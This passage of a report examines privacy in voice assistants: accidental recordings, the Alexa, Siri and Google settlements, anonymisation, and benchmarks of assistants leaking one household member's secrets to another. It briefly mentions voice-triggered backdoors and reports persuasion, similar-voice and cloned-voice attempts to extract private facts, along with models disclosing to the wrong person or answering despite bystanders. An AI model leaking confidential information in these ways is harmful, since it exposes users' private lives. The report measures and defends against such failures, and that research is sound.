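Even with anonymisation, linkability rose over ten turns of conversation, from 0.10 to 0.22 for SALM-Duplex with the disguised representation and from 0.17 to 0.33 for Moshi with disguised sound. The researchers didn't test whether their methods hid accent, age or health, or whether a disguised voice made the models more likely to mishear a name or an amount. For a bank, such errors could matter more than a small change in reply similarity.

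### Recordings that nobody asked for

People have some control over what they say to an assistant if they know it is listening, but accidental activation removes that control. A smart speaker runs a small program that continuously checks for a wake word, and the program sometimes mistakes other speech for it, as when "Are you serious?" activated Siri.

Even a very accurate detector will make mistakes because it makes so many decisions. If it checks the sound ten times a second, it makes 864,000 decisions a day, and an error rate of one in a million would cause about six accidental activations a week. These numbers are invented, and real errors would cluster around conversation and television. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) describes a case in which a television presenter's joke caused Amazon Echo speakers in viewers'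 homes to try to order a $160 doll's house.

Some systems use a second detector on a server to check the decision of the first wake-word detector. Ahmed (2024), in *Trustworthy User-Machine Interactions*, measured the two stages separately on Amazon Echo devices, using several wake words and speech that might be mistaken for them. She also measured how long the mistaken activations lasted at the cloud stage. A server check can stop the assistant from responding to a private conversation, but the server still needs some of the audio to make its decision, and a user who sees no response may not know that any was sent.

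Ahmed also designed a system, EKOS, that makes the decision by a majority vote among several devices. Each device uses a randomly chosen model and set of sound frequencies, so that the devices are less likely to make the same mistake. If each of three devices had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a phrase for the wake word, the chance that at least two would do so is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

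In tests with sound played through the air, EKOS was more accurate against accidental activations than any individual device, in every background noise tested. It needs several devices within earshot, so it wouldn't help someone with a single phone.

Companies have had people listen to recordings to check whether activations were accidental. An anonymous Apple subcontractor who checked whether Siri had activated correctly told the Guardian in 2019 that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. Such review can improve the detector, but it also lets strangers hear conversations the assistant should never have recorded.

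The subcontractor's account shows that reviewers may encounter such recordings, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary household produces them. The number of people who claim money in a later settlement doesn't show this either, since it depends on who hears about the settlement and applies.

### The Alexa children's case

In May 2023, the US government sued Amazon over Alexa's handling of recordings and location data. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Alexa's default settings kept children's and adults' recordings and transcripts indefinitely. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender.

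The complaint shows why audio and transcripts need separate deletion rules. It alleges that, until mid-2019, Amazon deleted a recording when a user asked but kept the transcript and continued to use it to improve Alexa. When the user selected "delete recording", the play button and the text disappeared from the screen, which suggested that both files had been deleted.

According to the complaint, 30,000 Amazon employees had permission to access users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, whether or not they listened to any, and about half of them had no business need for that access. The government also argued that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. Amazon said it kept children's recordings longer to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition.

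Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required the company to delete voice data, defined to include full transcripts, when users asked. Amazon also had to identify children's profiles unused for 18 months and delete the children's personal information unless a parent asked to keep it. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the order does not establish that the alleged conduct took place.

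After Amazon deletes someone's data, the order bars it from using that data to create or improve a model, but lets it keep using any model it built beforehand. Deleting a child's recordings therefore doesn't undo what a recogniser has already learned from them. The order doesn't address whether the child's speech could be recovered from such a model.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

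Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri activations. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) covers US owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained through an unintended activation between September 2014 and December 2024. They could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. They had to swear that Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation, but they did not need a recording to prove it.

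Apple denied all wrongdoing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Final Approval Order* (2025) approved the settlement as fair, adequate and reasonable, but that approval did not decide whether Apple had done anything wrong. The agreement also requires Apple to confirm that it has permanently deleted individual Siri audio recordings from before October 2019, but that clause doesn't mention transcripts.

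Some device owners claimed that Siri had disclosed their conversations to advertisers. In *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), Apple denies ever using Siri data to build marketing profiles, making it available for advertising or selling it. The settlement doesn't prove the owners' claim. An advertisement that appears soon after a conversation is weak evidence, because the person's searches or location could have prompted it.

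The Google Assistant case concerned "False Accepts". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines these as cases where a device detects a wake word that nobody has spoken, then records sound and sends it to Google. The $68 million settlement covers people who bought Google's devices. It also covers users and members of their households whose speech Google recorded through a False Accept or disclosed to an outside company for review. Some of these household members may never have agreed to use the device that recorded them.

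Google denied all the allegations, and according to the notice, the court had not decided whether Google did anything wrong. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge gave the settlement final approval on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Device buyers were expected to receive roughly $18 to $56 each, and people claiming only for a loss of privacy about $2 to $10.

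The difference partly reflects how far each group's case had progressed. Before the settlement, the court had allowed the buyers to sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition. It had refused this to users who were recorded accidentally and to those whose recordings had gone to human reviewers. The payments are therefore a poor measure of how much harm a recording caused.

### Amazon ends a local option

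If a recording never leaves the device, the user doesn't have to rely on a company's promise to delete it. Amazon once offered a limited form of this protection through a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". It worked on only three Echo models, and only in the United States with the device set to English, according to the technology site BGR.

Even with the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting on, Alexa sent audio to the cloud for calls, messages and voice ID, the feature that learns to recognise a user, according to text quoted in *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*. In March 2025, Amazon emailed users of the setting that it would stop working on 28 March (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). The company explained that its new generative AI features relied on its cloud's processing power.

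Amazon switched users who took no action to "Don't save recordings", as Gülen (2025) reports in *Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature*. Their speech would still go to Amazon, but Amazon would not keep the audio. The change replaced a technical limit with a promise that users can't easily check.

According to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025), choosing not to save recordings also disabled personalisation, so a household could no longer have both that level of privacy and an assistant that recognised its members' voices.

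### What each safeguard protects

| Safeguard | What was said | Who said it | Traits in the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition on the device | Little protection if the transcript goes to a server | Keeps the voice off the server | Keeps them off the server |
| Transcript redaction | Removes the details it finds | Removes names and numbers, but not the voice | No effect |
| Preech | Limits what an outside transcription service learns | Disguises the voice from that service | Probably hides some of them |
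| Short retention | Limits how much is stored at any time | The same | The same |
| Anonymisation | No effect | Makes the speaker harder to recognise | Uncertain |

Capable Apple devices process the audio of Siri requests entirely on the device unless the user chooses to share it. When a request needs a server, Apple labels the data with a random identifier instead of the user's account. These measures protect the user's voice better than what the user says. Apple has kept computer-generated transcripts by default since 2019, though users can delete them, according to TechRadar's *Apple to pay $95 million after Siri “unintentionally” recorded private convos*. A transcript that contains an address or a family member's name could still identify someone without an account attached.

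Redaction removes such details from a transcript, for example by replacing "Leicester Gym" with the label "payee", but the software has to find them first. If the recogniser writes "Lester Jim", software that searches for the customer's saved payees may leave the misspelled name in the log, where a person could easily work out what it meant. A looser search would catch more misspelled names but also remove harmless words that an investigator might need.

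Preech, another system that Ahmed describes, protects the recordings of people who want the accuracy of a commercial transcription service without trusting the company that runs it. Preech cuts a recording into short segments at pauses, so that each reveals less context. It withholds the sensitive words it finds and converts different speakers' voices into one. It also adds dummy segments, so that the service can't be sure which words came from the real recording.

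The dummy segments give a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn. Take two recordings whose word counts differ by no more than a chosen number of words. For any set of word counts S that the service might see, the limit is

P(S | first recording) ≤ e^ε × P(S | second recording) + δ.

Ahmed calculated costs for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the service had a 10% chance of seeing a certain result from the second recording, it could have at most a

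2.72 × 0.10 + 0.05 ≈ 32%

chance of seeing it from the first. The result would therefore be some evidence about which recording was real, but not proof. Protecting larger differences between recordings requires more dummy words, and the user has to pay the service to transcribe them. Cutting the speech into smaller pieces also improves privacy at the expense of accuracy.

Preech suits stored recordings better than live calls. A voice agent would have to remove the dummy text before it reached the dialogue state, without adding a noticeable delay. The bank would still need the real request, so Preech could hide a payment from the bank's transcription supplier but not from the bank.

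Short retention reduces how much speech a single leak could expose. If a household makes ten requests a week, a service that deletes recordings after three months holds about 130 of them at any time. One that deletes them after 18 months holds about 780, and one that never deletes them holds 2,600 after five years. These limits work only if they also apply to transcripts, backups and copies held by reviewers. The complaint against Amazon alleges that location data stayed in secondary storage after users asked to delete it, because deletion requests didn't reach that storage.

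Deleting audio quickly can destroy evidence that an investigator needs. A bank could keep only the few seconds of audio that led to each payment, for as long as the customer can dispute that payment, and delete the rest of the call. It should restrict access to those clips because even short ones contain the customer's voice.

### When the system needs to know the voice

Anonymisation conflicts with speaker verification. If an anonymiser works well, a bank can no longer check that a caller sounds like its customer. An assistant on a shared speaker would also be unable to tell whose calendar to open.

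A system could send the original sound to a separate verifier and only the disguised sound to the dialogue model. The verifier would return "match" or "no match", and the dialogue model, its logs and its memory would never receive the original voice. Anonymising the speech might also stop a backdoor triggered by a particular voice, though Krčo and colleagues found that an attacker could prepare for it. The bank would still have to store and protect a sample or vector of each customer's voice, but the exposure would be limited to one component.

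The verifier would also have to keep checking throughout the call, because if the anonymiser gave everyone the same voice, a stranger who spoke halfway through would sound like the customer to the dialogue model. CADV, the defence that looks for a second speaker, would have to examine the original audio for the same reason. A bank could avoid storing customers' voices by using a PIN or approval on a phone instead, but neither would show who was speaking later in the call.

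## Keeping one user's information from another

Even if no recording leaves the home, a shared assistant can repeat to one person what another has told it. Suppose Maya and Tom share a flat and a smart speaker. One evening, while Tom is out, Maya tells the speaker that she has a job interview on Thursday at two. At breakfast the next day, while both are talking to the speaker, Tom says that an engineer is coming to fix the boiler on Thursday at four. Later, Tom asks, "What's happening on Thursday?" The speaker should mention the engineer but not the interview.

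The risk grows with the amount an assistant remembers. *Your Home Remembers* (Sant, Luque and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that records and transcribes conversations at home, labels the speakers and searches the transcripts to answer later questions. People may also not know what an assistant has saved. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

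### When sharing is appropriate

The employer knows about Maya's interview, and she may have told her friends, so it isn't secret in the way a password is. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting where someone shared it. According to *Capable but Careless* (2026), a flow can break those norms because of who passes the information on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, or the terms on which it is shared, such as a promise of confidence. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient would expect a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer.

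A filter that searches for passwords and account numbers can't apply this test. The assistant has to identify who is asking, because the same sentence may be appropriate for one listener but not for another.

### Three levels of secrecy

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether nine audio-native models could keep one speaker's information from another. In each dialogue, someone tells the model something, and then either the same person or a different one asks about it. The benchmark has 7,107 utterances, about 33 hours of synthetic speech in English and Chinese, divided equally among three tiers.

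- **Tier 1:** The speaker orders the model to tell nobody. It must refuse everyone who asks, including that speaker.
- **Tier 2:** The speaker asks the model to keep the information between the two of them. It must answer that speaker and refuse anyone else.
- **Tier 3:** The speaker gives no instruction. The model must infer that the information is private, then follow the same rule as in Tier 2.

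The table shows the share of correct decisions in English. For comparison, the researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the dialogues as text, with every speaker correctly labeled.

| System | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled text | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 81% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, audio | 80% | 66% | 55% |
| Seven open models, audio | 27–73% | 48–50% | 48–52% |
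| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning, audio | 88% | 84% | 78% |

A model that ignores the speaker's identity will score about 50% on Tiers 2 and 3. If half the questions come from the owner of the secret, and the model withholds it with probability q whoever asks, its accuracy is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½.

The open models reached this score in different ways. On Tier 2 in English, Kimi-Audio refused 73% of the people who shouldn't have had an answer, but it must have refused the information's owners about as often. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-Omni answered nearly everyone, refusing only 12.5% of the people it should have refused.

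In Tier 3, the models were more likely to miss secrets that took social judgement to recognise. Career plans and personal beliefs each made up about 16–18% of the failures, while personal identifiers and illegal acts each made up 5–8%. A model might therefore easily reveal a secret like Maya's interview.

The results were similar with real speech. Eighteen volunteers recorded 586 utterances from the same fictional scripts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% on Tier 2 and 71% on Tier 3 in English. A later benchmark from the same group, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used these recordings to test newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 77% in English, but it still gave information to the wrong person about 36% of the time in English and half the time in Chinese. These tests included a reminder that the right answer might depend on who was speaking.

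### Recognising the speaker and applying the rule

A model can fail because it can't distinguish two voices, or because it distinguishes them but doesn't use the difference. To tell which, Wang and colleagues asked eight of the models whether two clips came from the same person. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so it had no basis for applying a rule that depends on who is speaking. GLM-4-Voice was right 74% of the time, yet it also scored 50% on Tier 2.

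Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about 92% of the time. With perfect labels, it applied the Tier 2 rule correctly 88% of the time. If its only further problem with audio were an 8% chance of confusing the speakers, and each confusion reversed its decision, its expected accuracy would be

0.92 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.12 ≈ 82%.

The model actually scored 66%. The calculation may overestimate how well the model recognised people, because comparing two clips is easier than noticing a new speaker during a conversation. Even so, the gap suggests that the model often failed to use the voice information available to it. Misheard words probably don't explain the gap, because the model answered 97% of questions correctly when one speaker asked about a harmless fact that another had mentioned.

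Wang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is common sense and knowledge of the world, not voice processing, but their results only partly support this. Between Tiers 2 and 3, having to judge what is private lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by only three points with perfect labels, but by 11 points with audio.

The format of the training data may be part of the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers usually train language models on conversations with a single "user", so messages from several people share one label. Another result from VoxPrivacy fits this explanation. The speaker changed in half of the test dialogues, and those dialogues accounted for 59–61% of the errors made by three open models, but only about half of the errors made with labelled text.

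A system that recognises the right user can still reveal private information if someone else hears the reply. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues tested sensitive requests with other people talking in the background. GPT-4o-Audio detected the background speech in 57.5% of clips when asked directly, but it warned the user or held back in only 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 94%, but in English it usually gave a warning and then answered anyway, so a bystander would still have heard the answer.

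### Training, persuasion and similar voices

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on more than 4,000 hours of similar dialogues and raised its English score from 50% to 84% on Tier 2 and from 50% to 78% on Tier 3. They adjusted the audio encoder and the component that connects it to the language model, so the gain probably came largely from making speaker information easier to use. They mixed in over 1,500 hours of ordinary speech tasks because training on the privacy dialogues alone raised the word error rate on clear audiobook speech from 1.3% to 6.0%.

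The same process produced the training and test dialogues, so the model might do worse on conversations with a different structure. On the human recordings, which use the same scripts as the benchmark, it scored 88% on Tier 2 and 80% on Tier 3.

The researchers also made Tier 2 harder by inserting unrelated conversation before the question, having the second speaker use persuasion (for example, claiming to be the owner's mother), or choosing a second speaker whose voice closely resembled the owner's.

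| Test | Fine-tuned Kimi-Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original Tier 2 | 84% | 66% |
| Unrelated conversation | 80% | 65% |
| Persuasion | 80% | 64% |
| Similar voice | 78% | 61% |

The similar voices belonged to other speakers in the collection. VoxPrivacy didn't test a clone made to imitate the owner, which could well be more effective.

### Disclosure over several turns

A curious flatmate can ask more than once. If Gemini 3 Pro told the wrong person 36% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in three attempts would be

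1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that refuses one question is likely to refuse a similar one.

Sharma and colleagues measured disclosure over longer conversations, although only between text agents. Each agent had the memories of a fictional person, with an average of 147 personal details, and the pair discussed a task such as negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 judged which details were appropriate to share. Each agent is entitled to some of the other's information, and an agent fails if it shares too much. The test has no impostor, unlike VoxPrivacy.

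With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share of inappropriate details disclosed roughly tripled, from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to 4.9% in six-turn ones. This increase was unusually large. The share rose by a factor of 1.4 with Llama 3.1 8B and stayed about the same with Qwen3-8B. In the six-turn conversations, disclosure per turn usually peaked in the first two turns, but later turns still added to the total.

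Instructing the agents to follow contextual integrity reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's six-turn rate from 4.9% to 2.8%. Among the seven models that started conversations, those that shared more of the information the task required also tended to disclose more that they should have withheld. All seven were fairly small open models, and the agents had no voices to recognise, so these rates can't be applied directly to a voice assistant.

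### Profiles and access rules

An assistant could instead limit what the model receives. Wang and colleagues argue against relying on this because they think external checks either require everyone to register in advance or separate users' histories so strictly that the assistant can't help them as a group. They conclude that the model itself must learn when to share information. Two later designs address much of this objection.

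*From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't require speakers to register in advance. It compares each speaker's voice vector with those it has stored and creates a new profile if none is close enough. It saves each speaker's statements in their profile, and when someone asks a question, it searches only the profile that matches their voice. If no profile matches, it retrieves no personal memories.

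Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, keeps a single shared memory but labels each fact with the people who were present when the assistant learned it. Software adds a fact to the model's prompt only if

people present now ⊆ people present then,

which means that everyone present now was also present then. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public facts. Liu designed the rule for an assistant that serves one owner across private and group chats, but a household could use it too.

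In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the prompt. This follows from the rule, so the test mainly checks that the software applied it correctly. Repeated questions and persuasion can't extract a fact the model has never received. For direct searches, Liu's system also responds "not found" whether a fact is forbidden or doesn't exist, so the response doesn't reveal that there is a secret, as "I can't tell you that" would.

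### The same question under each design

The table shows what would happen if different people asked about Thursday. Separate profiles store each event under the person who mentioned it.

| Who asks | Model decides | Separate profiles | Liu's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, alone | Both events, if it recognises her | Interview only | Both events |
| Tom, alone | Should mention only the engineer | Engineer only | Engineer only |
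| Maya, with Tom talking nearby | Should warn her or wait | Interview, aloud | Engineer only |
| A guest, alone | Should mention neither, unless the guest needs to know | Neither | Neither |
| Tom, mistaken for Maya | Probably both | Interview only | Both events |
| Someone using a clone of Maya's voice | Probably both | Interview only | Both events |

Separate profiles keep the interview private when Tom asks, but they prevent Maya from asking about an engineer she discussed at breakfast. They also reveal the interview when she asks in front of him, because the system checks only the voice of the person asking. Liu's rule handles both cases correctly.

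However, who was present is only a rough guide to what people want to share. If the guest will be opening the door to the engineer on Thursday, telling them about the visit would be appropriate, and a good model could infer that, but Liu's rule would prevent the system from telling them. The rule would also keep the interview from Tom even after Maya had told him about it elsewhere. Liu accepts this overblocking because letting the system infer who may know a fact would create a new way for the fact to leak.

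A household could combine the approaches by letting the model withhold facts that the rule allows it to release, but never release facts that the rule forbids. To share more widely, Tom would have to say, "Tell our guest about the engineer."

### When the voice match is wrong

None of these designs keeps Maya's interview from Tom once the system mistakes him for her. Liu assumes the system has identified everyone correctly, but identifying people is easier in a chat with named accounts than in a kitchen. A microphone also can't detect someone who is listening silently. If Tom were reading quietly in the corner, the system would treat Maya as alone and announce her interview aloud.

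A stricter voice check would reduce such disclosures but also lock Maya out of her own memories more often. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold that accepted about 2% of other people's voices and compared later recordings with each person's first one. The check rejected 29.8% of genuine recordings made within a day and 55.6% of those made about a year later. With a stronger voice model, the rejection rate was lower but still more than doubled over the year, from 5.2% to 13.0%.

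The system can adapt to a changing voice by averaging new recordings into the stored vector, but it may add a recording of the wrong person. If Maya's profile contains three recordings and the system adds one of Tom's by mistake, his voice makes up a quarter of the average, and the next mistake becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a closer match to update the stored voice than to assign a turn to a profile. In their simulated conversations, updating the voice this way led to better answers to personal questions than keeping a fixed sample. Nobody gained access to another user's memory, but the system still sometimes saved one person's words in another's profile.

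Such errors can cause harm later, as in an example from *AFA* (2026) where a grandmother asks about her medication and gets a reply shaped by her grandson's earlier questions about games. The opposite error, splitting one person's history between two profiles, could make deletion incomplete. If Maya asked the speaker to forget her interview, it might delete only the copy in the profile that matched her voice that day. Xu and colleagues warn that mixed-up memories and incomplete deletion may appear only after repeated use, so short dialogues like those in VoxPrivacy can't reveal them.

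A cloned voice is harder to stop because it is made to match the user's, and the clones that Hong and colleagues tested often passed a voice check. For private facts, the speaker could send the answer to Maya's phone instead of saying it aloud. As long as only Maya could unlock the phone, this would hide the interview from someone using a clone of her voice, a flatmate mistaken for her, and anyone listening nearby. She would need to have the phone with her.
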